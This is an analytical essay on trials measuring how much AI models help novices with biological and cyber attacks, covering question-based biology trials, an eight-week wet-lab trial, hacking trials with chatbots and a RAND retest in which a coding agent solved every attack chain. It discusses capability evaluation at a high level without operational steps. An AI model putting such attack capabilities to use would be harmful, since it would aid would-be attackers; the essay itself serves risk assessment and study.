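Even at Anthropic, trials are only part of the evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines how the company judged whether a later model could replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. According to the review, the judgement depended mostly on red-teaming, in which people probe a model for dangerous abilities. Red-teaming can show where a model's advice fails, but it does not measure uplift because it has no control group.

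### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

Zhang and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks and recorded people's progress along the way. Their trial, published in February 2026, had 57 participants in two groups with different study designs.

Ten participants had backgrounds outside science and engineering, such as English, film or sociology, although one was studying computer science. Over two months, they worked through 206 questions in six sets, alternating between working with and without AI from one task to the next. Each person serves as their own comparison, which cancels out differences in ability. But people keep what they learned with AI when they move on to a question without it, so the design may understate AI's effect. It also means that most of the answers came from only ten people.

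The other 47 participants had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. They did the longer tasks, which made up the remaining two sets: three coding tasks and a six-part virology task. Participants usually did one task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

People in the AI arm could choose among several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They could also request one long research report per hour. The time cap was 1.5 hours per question for four of the question sets, and four hours and six hours for the other two. It was five hours for each coding task and 13 hours for the virology task. The table shows average scores for five of the tasks and task sets.

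| Task or task set | Time cap | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on handling human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Coding task on which nobody scored | 5 hours | 0% | 0% |
| Long virology task | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Overall, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a gain of about 13 percentage points that made the AI arm about three and a half times as accurate as the control arm. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI arm as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, which is 18%. If the control arm's true accuracy is 5%, the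 confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% in the AI arm.

The risk ratio (4.0) and the odds ratio (6.1) are further apart on the questions about human pathogens, where correct answers were more common.

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which they had expert results. On virology troubleshooting, the novices averaged 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the time cap for novices on that set was 90 minutes. Experts might have scored higher with 90 minutes. Models working alone also often beat the assisted novices.

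### What the checkpoints show

Participants submitted their best answers every 30 minutes and rated their confidence. On three of the question sets, Zhang and colleagues measured how many changes an answer would need to be fully correct. The AI arm's answers needed fewer changes at every checkpoint, so its lead did not depend on when the researchers ended the trial.

The gap between the arms was still growing, because the AI arm's scores were rising on most sets while the control arm's were largely flat. A longer session would probably have raised the AI arm's scores further. However, half the sets had a cap of 1.5 hours, which allowed only three checkpoints, too few to show where scores would level off.

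The flat line for the control arm is harder to interpret because participants could stop when they felt they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint, possibly after a single unproductive half hour. Someone planning an attack over several months could return to the problem the next day, read a textbook or ask a friend who knows biology. A higher cap would not have captured this, because people who felt stuck could still have left early. To learn whether the control arm had reached a ceiling, the researchers would have had to ask some people to continue or bring them back later.

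Confidence could also lead people in either arm to stop too soon, since someone who is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to use the remaining time. Participants in the AI arm were more confident than those in the control arm at every checkpoint, and many reported confidence of 90% or more. When participants said they were completely certain, their average score was about 45% in the AI arm and about 35% in the control arm.

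### Why the 13-hour task showed no gain

AI helped on all of the eight task sets except the longest. On that set, the control arm averaged 58.2% and the AI arm 53.4%, a statistically insignificant difference. The AI arm did better on one of its six parts and the control arm on three.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people without AI may have caught up because of the materials they were given rather than the 13 hours they had. They gave every participant the published paper that describes the method behind the task and set aside two hours for studying it. Participants therefore only had to interpret the relevant paper, not find it, and the researchers suspect that AI has less to add at that stage.

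If this explanation is right, AI would mainly save time on such a task. A person without AI could eventually find the paper by searching, so giving the paper to the control arm resembles giving it more time to search. AI's advantage would therefore shrink for an attacker who could spend weeks in the literature. This would not apply to tasks where the answer is spread over many papers or where a beginner would not recognize the right paper.

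The evidence for Zhang and colleagues' explanation is thin, however. Only about 15 people did the task, so a moderate benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also left a required section out of the instructions by mistake, and dropped three of the ten marking criteria for the last part as a result. Above all, the longest task was also the one that came with the key paper, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the time from the effect of the paper. Researchers could separate the two by giving the paper to a random half of each arm. If AI helped only the people without the paper, that would support the explanation.

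### What longer sessions would have added

Longer sessions would have added almost nothing on OpenAI's short tasks, since nearly everyone had finished. On most of Zhang and colleagues' task sets, they would probably have widened the gap between people with and without AI, at least at first. In Anthropic's virology trials, extra days may have helped people without AI, but nobody knows how much they helped people with it, because the model and the deadline changed together.

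Anthropic could settle much of this at little cost by asking participants to save their protocol at the end of each day and having graders score every version without knowing which day it came from. Comparing each participant's versions would show how quickly critical failures disappear with and without AI. If the control arm had 11 failures after one day and eight after four, while the AI arm stayed at five, AI would mainly be saving time. If both arms levelled off and the gap remained, a longer deadline would not remove the uplift.

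But more hours at a desk cannot fix every mistake. Graders identify critical failures only after the trial, so participants get no such feedback while they work. They can reread the protocol, compare sources or ask the model again, and 83% of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study tried to verify the models' answers. But a beginner may not know which step looks wrong. One RAND team said that the longer it used its chatbot, the more fact-checking it had to do. When a model builds on an unworkable idea without challenging it, as graders saw with Mythos Preview, extra hours may only add detail to a plan that would fail.

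RAND's trial supports the same conclusion. After up to 80 hours of work per person, no team, with or without a chatbot, had produced a plan that the experts considered satisfactory. An attacker with a laboratory would find out when a step failed and could ask a model why. A desk trial leaves out both the failed experiments and the chance to learn from them, so it could overstate or understate what AI adds over several months.

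## Eight weeks in a laboratory

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could learn from failed experiments. The research non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. With 153 novices, it is the largest published wet-lab trial of uplift. A statistician randomly assigned 77 novices to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Both arms could use a fully equipped laboratory free of charge for four hours every weekday. The total of 156 hours was about ten times as long as Anthropic gave biologists to write a virology protocol.

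### Five tasks and no instructions

Four in five participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had five tasks. The first, a warm-up, was to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. For cell culture, they had to keep human cells alive and multiplying through three successive transfers. For cloning, they had to join pieces of DNA into two specified molecules, with no errors that mattered. For virus production, they had to get cells to make a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The last task was to measure the amount of a certain RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, in a sample.

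Cell culture, cloning and virus production are the core of the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, so the main outcome was success at all three. For safety, the researchers chose harmless, unrelated materials for the three tasks, and nobody used the product of one task in the next. Completing all three is therefore easier than carrying out the whole procedure.

Participants got a goal for each task but had to find a procedure themselves, learn to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but they worked alone and could not post questions online. Hong and colleagues also forbade them to study the tasks at home, and the AI arm had no access to the models outside sessions. The 156 hours therefore had to cover reading as well as laboratory work. Someone who was free to study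 at home could easily have put in twice the hours over the same eight weeks.

### Results by task

Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI arm would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

The table's success rates come from Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the differences and ratios come from the full paper. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

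| Task | Control arm (of 76) | AI arm (of 77) | Risk difference, points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
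| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm succeeded (P = 0.059). The restricted mean time to success, with a limit of 53 days, was 33.3 days in the AI arm and 39.3 days in the control arm. Participants typically needed three attempts in the AI arm and four in the control arm.

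Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI arm and 63% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference. AI may have affected who dropped out, which weakens this evidence. A significant result was also easier to get because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons and used one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit from AI.

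Differences in participants' reasoning ability mattered about as much as access to AI. The odds of success at cell culture were 1.8 times as high in the AI arm as in the control arm, and 1.9 times as high for a participant who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning.

Part of the AI arm's lead in virus production came from the previous task, cell culture, which participants had to complete first. In the AI arm, 53 people succeeded at cell culture, compared with 42 in the control arm. Of these, 26% in the AI arm and 21% in the control arm went on to produce the virus. This gap is narrower than the one in the table, but the comparison is only a rough guide because the groups are no longer random samples.

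The virus-production result also depends on how much virus the researchers required for a pass. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which arm, they lowered the requirement to a fifth of the original target because the small quantities of material they had supplied made that target unrealistic. Ten people in each arm reached the task's intermediate milestone. In the AI arm, more people passed the final test than reached the milestone, so the milestone was a poor measure of partial progress.

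### Evidence from partial progress

Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together to use more of the data. They used results on each task to inform the estimates for the others, and allowed for differences in ability between participants. For a typical task of this kind, the analysis gives a risk ratio of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

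The same analysis estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, even though the observed ratio was 0.79, because the AI arm's better results on other tasks pull the estimate up. Using those results is reasonable if AI helps with laboratory work in general. But if AI helps with growing cells and hinders cloning, an average over the tasks is a poor guide to its effect on someone who has to do both. The researchers also planned this analysis only after the trial.

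Another analysis split the last four tasks into small steps, such as starting, requesting materials and requesting the correct ones. The AI arm was ahead on 21 of 22 steps. Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, presumably because it divides the tasks differently. For each task, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. The steps are not independent tests, so these figures are less impressive than they look. If more people in one arm start a task, that arm will tend to stay ahead at every later step, even if AI doesn't help after the start.

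The one exception was the last step of cloning. In the AI arm, 22 people made at least one acceptable DNA molecule and 12 of them finished the task, while in the control arm 18 people got that far and 14 finished. With such small numbers, the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who reach a step with AI will finish at the same rate as people who reach it without AI.

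### Why eight weeks was still short

Participants had eight weeks for the whole workflow, but they could not start every task immediately. They first had to reach a minimum standard at measuring liquids or spend ten days trying. Cloning appears to have been open for about 44 days and virus production for about 39, judging by the periods over which the researchers measured time to success. The RNA task opened at the 23rd session for logistical reasons, which left 17 sessions, or 68 hours, to work on it.

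Participants had to succeed at cell culture first, which took much more time than the official schedule suggests. Half the AI arm had succeeded by day 31 of 53 and half the control arm by day 45, which left the median control participant about eight days for virus production. Some of the waiting was unavoidable, since cells take time to grow and laboratories take time to check DNA. Attempts were unlimited, but the median number was two in both arms on each of the last three tasks.

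Participants also had to divide their time between the tasks, and they chose which to work on. In the AI arm, 12 people completed cloning and 14 produced the virus, but only four did both. In the control arm, 14 completed cloning, nine produced the virus and five did both. Some of those who completed only one task might have completed the other with another month. Others may have been good at only one kind of work.

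The published restricted means imply that the nine people who fully succeeded finished two to three weeks before the end on average. That would be consistent with completions starting around the end of the third week and continuing at a steady rate. At that rate, four more weeks would have added seven or eight successes, nearly doubling the total. But nine people are too few to distinguish a steady rate from one that was already falling, so another month might have added much less.

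### What planners and forecasters expected

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per arm, they had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large.

Outside forecasters also expected too much. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives the median forecasts.

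| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, especially about people without AI. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, or how long it takes.

The planners expected AI to help most with cloning, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%, and hardly at all with cell culture, where they assumed success rates of 53% without AI and 58% with it. The trial found the opposite pattern. The control arm's success rate in cell culture was close to the assumed rate, although Hong and colleagues describe it as much higher than anticipated. In cloning and virus production, the control arm's success rate was less than a third of the assumed rate.

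These low rates left the trial with little statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. To detect a doubling with 90% power, the trial would have needed about 440 people per arm.

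The result is still evidence against the forecasts. The median forecaster expected a gap of 15 percentage points and the planners expected almost 22, but the upper limit of the confidence interval is 6.9. The trial is much less decisive in relative terms. Both groups expected AI to slightly more than double the success rate, and the confidence interval for the risk ratio does not rule that out, since its upper limit is 2.62. Whether the forecasters were wrong about AI or mainly about how much novices can do in eight weeks therefore depends partly on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio.

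Sixty-five forecasters answered a second survey after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most forecasters thought that success in eight weeks would be strongly correlated with success at the complete procedure over several months, but nobody has followed novices for long enough to test this.

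### Too little time or too little help

Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or longer trials to give participants enough time to finish. Active Site also lists the "compressed timeframe" among the likely reasons for the low success rates. The short timeframe is a good explanation for why so few people finished, but a less convincing one for why the AI arm did no better, because both arms had the same deadline.

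If AI had made people much faster, the short deadline should have increased the risk ratio. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the task has three sequential steps and 40% of people could eventually finish it. For 6.6% of the control arm to finish in 156 hours, each step would have to take about 111 hours on average. If AI doubled the speed of every step, 21% of the AI arm would have finished, giving a risk ratio of 3.2. The trial's confidence interval excludes a ratio that high. The actual workflow was not a simple sequence, since people could work on cloning while their cells grew, but the trial is still fairly good evidence against a large speedup across all steps.

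A smaller increase is harder to rule out. Times to success in cell culture are consistent with the AI arm being about 45% faster. If it had been that much faster on all three steps of the example, its success rate would have risen to 13%, which is close to the highest rate compatible with the data.

The cell culture task gives the best indication of what more time would do, because most people succeeded at it. Suppose everyone in both arms could eventually do the task, and AI only made people 45% faster. The times by which half of each arm succeeded would then imply success rates at the end of the trial of 56% in the control arm and 69% in the AI arm. The actual rates were 55% and 69%. Under the same assumptions, the control arm would reach 80% and the AI arm 91% in a trial twice as long, and the gap would shrink to six points in one three times as long.

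However, a different explanation fits the data almost as well. If 70% of the control arm and 90% of the AI arm could ever succeed, the expected success rates at the end of the trial would be 54% and 67%. With unlimited time, the gap would grow from 13 points to 20. Even on the task with the most successes, eight weeks was not long enough to tell whether AI saved people time or enabled more of them to succeed at all.

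In the warm-up task, the AI arm had an early lead that later shrank. Half of the AI arm could measure liquids accurately after two days, compared with three days for the control arm, a statistically significant difference. By the end, the success rates were 82% in the AI arm and 78% in the control arm.

More time would probably not have fixed the AI arm's problems with cloning. AI users requested their first materials sooner than the control arm but got the correct ones at a similar rate, because the models often recommended the wrong materials or made mistakes with the DNA sequences. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, also partly attributes the cloning failures to wrong advice. A persistent user might eventually discover the mistake, but asking the same model again could just as easily produce another.

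Participants' opinions support the same conclusion. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If lack of time had been the main problem, AI users would probably have valued the help more as the deadline approached, although frustration with the tasks could also have affected their answers.

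On balance, the deadline explains the low success rates, and limited help from AI is most of the reason the arms differed so little. A longer trial would be worth running even if AI gives limited help, because it would yield more information from the same number of participants. At the steady rate estimated above, another four weeks would raise the control arm's success rate to about 11%. Detecting a doubling of the odds would then take about 280 people per arm instead of 440, so 150 participants would still be too few.

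Researchers could also divide a procedure into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the one before, for instance by giving everyone healthy cells for virus production, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends. Everyone would then have the full period for the hard tasks. But the trial would no longer measure how delays accumulate over a whole project, as they would for a real attacker.

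### The Los Alamos pilot

That recommendation came from a much shorter trial, published in December 2025. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and gave half of them OpenAI's o1 as well as internet access. The task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein from DNA that the researchers supplied. It took about three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

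| | Control arm (of 5) | AI arm (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed at first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Completed within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Protein confirmed by a laboratory test | 2 | 3 |

A second attempt halved the risk difference from 40 to 20 percentage points and reduced the risk ratio from 3 to 1.33. This would fit with AI mainly helping people avoid mistakes they would otherwise learn from. But with five people in each arm, chance alone would produce a gap in AI's favour at least as large as the one after the first attempt about a quarter of the time. The second attempt gave people extra time, but those who were stuck also got brief advice from an expert, which real attackers might not have.

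Most failures came on the second day, when participants had to grow the bacteria and start protein production at the right moment. All five AI users and four of the five others succeeded on the first day. If the researchers had stopped then, they would have seen almost no difference between the groups.

AI did not always save time. Some users found o1's long answers slow to read. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers tried a ChatGPT model that could watch and talk to participants. People found it distracting, and it told them to press red buttons on machines that had no red buttons.

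Most of the control arm eventually completed the task, so the researchers thought it was too easy to reveal uplift. They suggest making it harder for people without AI, for instance by limiting time, providing incomplete materials or mislabelling samples. A tighter deadline would make differences between the arms easier to detect, but it would also exaggerate how much AI helps an attacker who has no deadline. Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their workflow was so hard that almost nobody in either arm finished it. A useful trial needs a deadline by which a fair share of the control arm succeeds, and a pilot with ten people is too small to identify that deadline.

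### Other laboratory evidence

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a more favourable picture of AI's help. In its internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed, but this may be because people who are doing well have more to ask about. The institute gives no success rates, durations or control-arm results, so these findings are not evidence of uplift.

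The institute reports that non-experts who used AI to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Hong and colleagues found no comparable benefit in the laboratory. The tasks, participants and models differed, but the contrast suggests that much of AI's benefit in written work does not carry over to laboratory work, at least within a few weeks.

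No new wet-lab uplift trial seems to have appeared between February and early December 2026. The SecureBio and RAND study reanalysed the 2025 data, and OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, describes a benchmark of 100 tasks in which AI agents working alone interpret experimental results. Active Site intends to repeat its trial and suggests extending the method to more experienced people, such as PhD students.

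After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median forecast of 7% for the AI arm's success rate if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given how badly the same people had predicted the first trial. They may have treated one small result as more precise than it was.

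The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped lead it. Developers rarely have time for such a trial before a release, so METR proposes running large trials separately from releases, about every six months, to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do.

Six-month trials would fit badly into such a schedule, because the models would be out of date before anyone had analysed the results. METR also raises the idea of a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting participants as new models come out. Some participants in each group could stay for several months, letting researchers learn how success changes with time while still getting early results on the newest models.

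## Cyber trials: eight hours with a chatbot, then the same tasks with an agent

A hacking trial needs no laboratory, and participants learn within seconds whether an attempt has worked, whereas a biologist may wait days for cells to grow. Participants can therefore make far more attempts in eight hours at a computer than at a laboratory bench.

The tasks usually come from capture-the-flag contests, where students and professionals practise their skills. The organisers build a program or computer system with a deliberate weakness and hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind it. Anyone who submits the flag has solved the challenge, so researchers don't need experts to grade the results. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports that contests rarely reuse a solution, which makes it hard to succeed by copying an old answer.

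Many challenges test a single skill, while an attack chain combines several steps of a real intrusion, such as finding out what is running on the target, identifying a weakness, getting in and taking full control. Each step depends on the one before, so a participant who gets stuck at the second step never reaches the fourth.

### Meta's one-hour trial

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial in which 62 Meta employees attacked practice machines with and without help from Llama 3 405B, then the company's largest model. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Everyone spent an hour on one machine with a search engine, then an hour on another with a search engine and the model. The model was a chatbot without safety filters, and participants had to copy its suggestions into their own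 command window.

The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed, from mapping the target to taking full control. Out of a possible 124 phases, novices completed 32 without the model and 39 with it. No novice completed all four phases on either machine. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model than without it. Neither difference was statistically significant (P = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts).

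Everyone used the model in the second hour, which makes the novices' seven extra phases hard to interpret. The novices may have learned something from the first machine, while other participants may have been tired or late for a meeting. The researchers randomized which machine came first, but not whether people started with the model. If half of them had started with it, practice and fatigue would have affected both conditions about equally.

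One hour was also very short. No novice finished, even though users of Hack The Box, the training platform that hosts the machines, mostly rated them in the easiest three of ten difficulty categories. Wan and colleagues timed each phase from the end of the previous one, so a person who spent 50 minutes on the first two had ten left for the third. The people who ran out of time were probably slower than the rest, so treating them as censored may overstate performance in later phases, both with and without the model.

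Of the 31 novices, 22 felt that they learned faster with the model, but Wan and colleagues found only a very weak relationship between how participants felt about the model and how much time they saved.

### RAND's eight-hour trial

Aguirre and colleagues gave people more time and much better models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on three attack chains covering network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours, and half of them used the models as chatbots while the rest worked without AI.

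AI generally made no statistically significant difference to the share of people who completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, the difference in completion rates with and without AI was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

An increase of 18 points would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size cannot measure it precisely. If each arm had 39 novices and 20% of those without AI finished, the 95% confidence interval for an 18-point gap would be about −2 to +38 points. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain. If each arm also had 39 technical participants and about half of them finished, the 13-point difference between the two gaps would have a margin of error of about 30 points. RAND suggests that AI may help less skilled people most, as other studies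 have found, but describes the evidence as limited. Technical participants may also have gained less because more of them could complete the easiest chain without AI.

The results for the harder chains show a clear floor effect, so they cannot show whether AI doubled or tripled a tiny chance of success. They do limit how high that chance could have been. If all 78 or so people in the AI arm had failed, the upper 95% confidence limit for the success rate would be about 5%. RAND could therefore be fairly confident that 2025 chatbots would not get most people like these through the harder chains in eight hours.

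Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant either. Comparing only finishers is also a poor way to measure speed, because all their times must fall within the deadline. If people work at a constant speed and would need 20 hours on average, those who finish within eight hours will take 3.7 hours on average. If AI doubles everyone's speed, the finishers' average falls only to 3.5 hours, even though the share who finish rises from 33% to 55%. Under this model, a 2.2-fold gap among finishers would imply that AI made people about 11 times as fast. More likely, AI shortened the time people needed to get started, or chance had a large effect because so few people finished.

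### Help with getting started

For novices, AI helped most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills, the motivation to continue or both, rather than making every step easier. Schachner and Wachter (2026) point out in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* that beginners often have trouble with complicated tools and obscure procedures. A chatbot can explain these even if it cannot plan an attack.

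AI help with the early steps of a task can have little effect on how many people finish it. Suppose a task has eight steps, and people without AI have a 70% chance of getting past each one. AI raises that chance to 90% for the first two steps and doesn't change it for the other six.

| | Control arm | AI arm | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the second step | 49% | 81% | 32 points | 1.65 |
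| Past the eighth step | 5.8% | 9.5% | 3.8 points | 1.65 |

The risk ratio stays the same, but the risk difference shrinks to about an eighth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the end, researchers would need about 780 people per arm, ten times as many as RAND had. The uplift may have appeared strongest at the beginning partly because too few people reached the later questions to measure it there.

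The implications for a patient attacker depend on why novices got further with AI. If AI taught them the basics, a person without it could learn the same things from books and courses, and the advantage would shrink over several weeks. If AI kept people from giving up, some of them might never have become attackers without it. Because of this second possibility, RAND recommends that AI developers focus on not enabling new would-be attackers.

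*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, did find a significant effect by measuring partial progress. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight short hacking tasks, using either code written by mid-2025 models or only the internet. People with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and were ahead on seven of the eight tasks.

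However, a second analysis, which treated each task as one observation, was inconclusive. The estimated chance that a random person with AI code would do better than a random person without it was 59% (confidence interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no effect. Che and colleagues also found that weaker participants gained the most. If the researchers identified these participants by their scores without AI, part of the gain may not be due to AI, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time.

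### The same tasks with an agent

In June 2026, four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a retest of the same challenges using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its models write and run programs on a computer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened only minimally, when a process got stuck.

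| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI o3 and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Form of AI | Chatbot | Agent |
| Who did the work | 157 participants, half of them with AI | The agent, with light supervision |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Control arm | About half the participants | None |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved them all |

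In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Some of the times and costs may therefore not describe an attack from scratch. Sperisen and colleagues consider this a risk in itself, since an agent could exploit a system that its owners had only partly repaired after an earlier attack.

The retest cannot show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from using an agent, because RAND changed both at once. RAND also replaced the novices with an agent that researchers supervised, so the retest had no control arm and no group using the new models as chatbots. Novices using Opus 4.6 as a chatbot might also have completed the harder chains, or they might have made the same mistakes as before when carrying out its advice.

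### Better models or more independence

Evidence from other tests suggests that both changes mattered. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Every model worked as an agent, so the switch from chatbot to agent cannot explain this improvement.

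Agents driven by weak models achieve little. In 2024, Wan and colleagues also gave Llama 3 405B direct control of an attacking machine. It could find out what was running on the target but could not exploit the weaknesses it found. The agent was simple, and a better design might have helped, though probably not by much. Tang and colleagues compared four agent designs and found that all did similarly badly with weaker models.

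With a good model, an agent can avoid mistakes that people make when they use a chatbot. Tang and colleagues studied 41 people who had an AI assistant in a 24-hour university contest, and ran agents on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points for $96, which would have placed it second among the human teams. The researchers attribute many of the participants' failures to poor instructions and missing context rather than to the models' limits. But they tried 12 combinations of agent and model, and comparing only the best one with the human teams favors the agents. The participants could also choose from a wider range of models, while the agents all used versions of Claude. The contest therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using an agent either.

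A larger contest offers similar but weaker evidence. In November 2025, Hack The Box had human teams and teams using AI agents compete on 36 challenges over 72 hours. About 73% of the 120 AI teams and 46% of the 958 human teams solved at least one challenge, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' rate overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. Teams chose whether to use AI, which could explain some of the gap, although Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, calls the comparison controlled.

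The newer model and the switch to an agent may not each account for a fixed share of the improvement, because how much an agent helps depends on its model. Suppose 2% of novices finish with an old chatbot, 10% with either a new chatbot or an old agent, and 90% with a new agent. Switching to an agent then adds 8 percentage points with the old model and 80 with the new one.

To measure this, researchers could randomly assign novices to a control arm, an old chatbot, a new chatbot, an old agent or a new agent. They could also run both agents without participants, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. A cheaper first step would be to run the 2025 models as agents on RAND's challenges. If Opus 4.1 solved them all, the main limitation of the original trial was giving participants chatbots rather than agents. If it failed, better models must account for much of the change.

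### How to read a null result from a short trial

RAND's first trial tested whether people using 2025 chatbots could complete certain attacks in eight hours. They almost never completed the harder chains, and the retest gives no reason to doubt that result. But the result doesn't show that AI adds little to these attacks in general. The retest describes capabilities as of April 2026, so by the time RAND published the trial in May, anyone could buy an agent that solved every challenge.

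The original control arm still provides a rough comparison with the agent. Almost nobody without AI completed the harder chains in eight hours, while the agent completed each one in less than an hour. That gap is far too wide to be due to chance. If novices can run the agent as well as RAND's researchers did, AI now raises success on these chains by nearly 100 percentage points.

No novices took part in the retest. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could solve the challenges, which is plausible because the instructions they gave the agent required no expertise. They acknowledge that some people may find the tool daunting, although a chatbot can help them install it. A novice might also interrupt an agent that was doing well, or fail to notice that it was stuck. Even if a third of novices failed for these reasons, the uplift would be very large.

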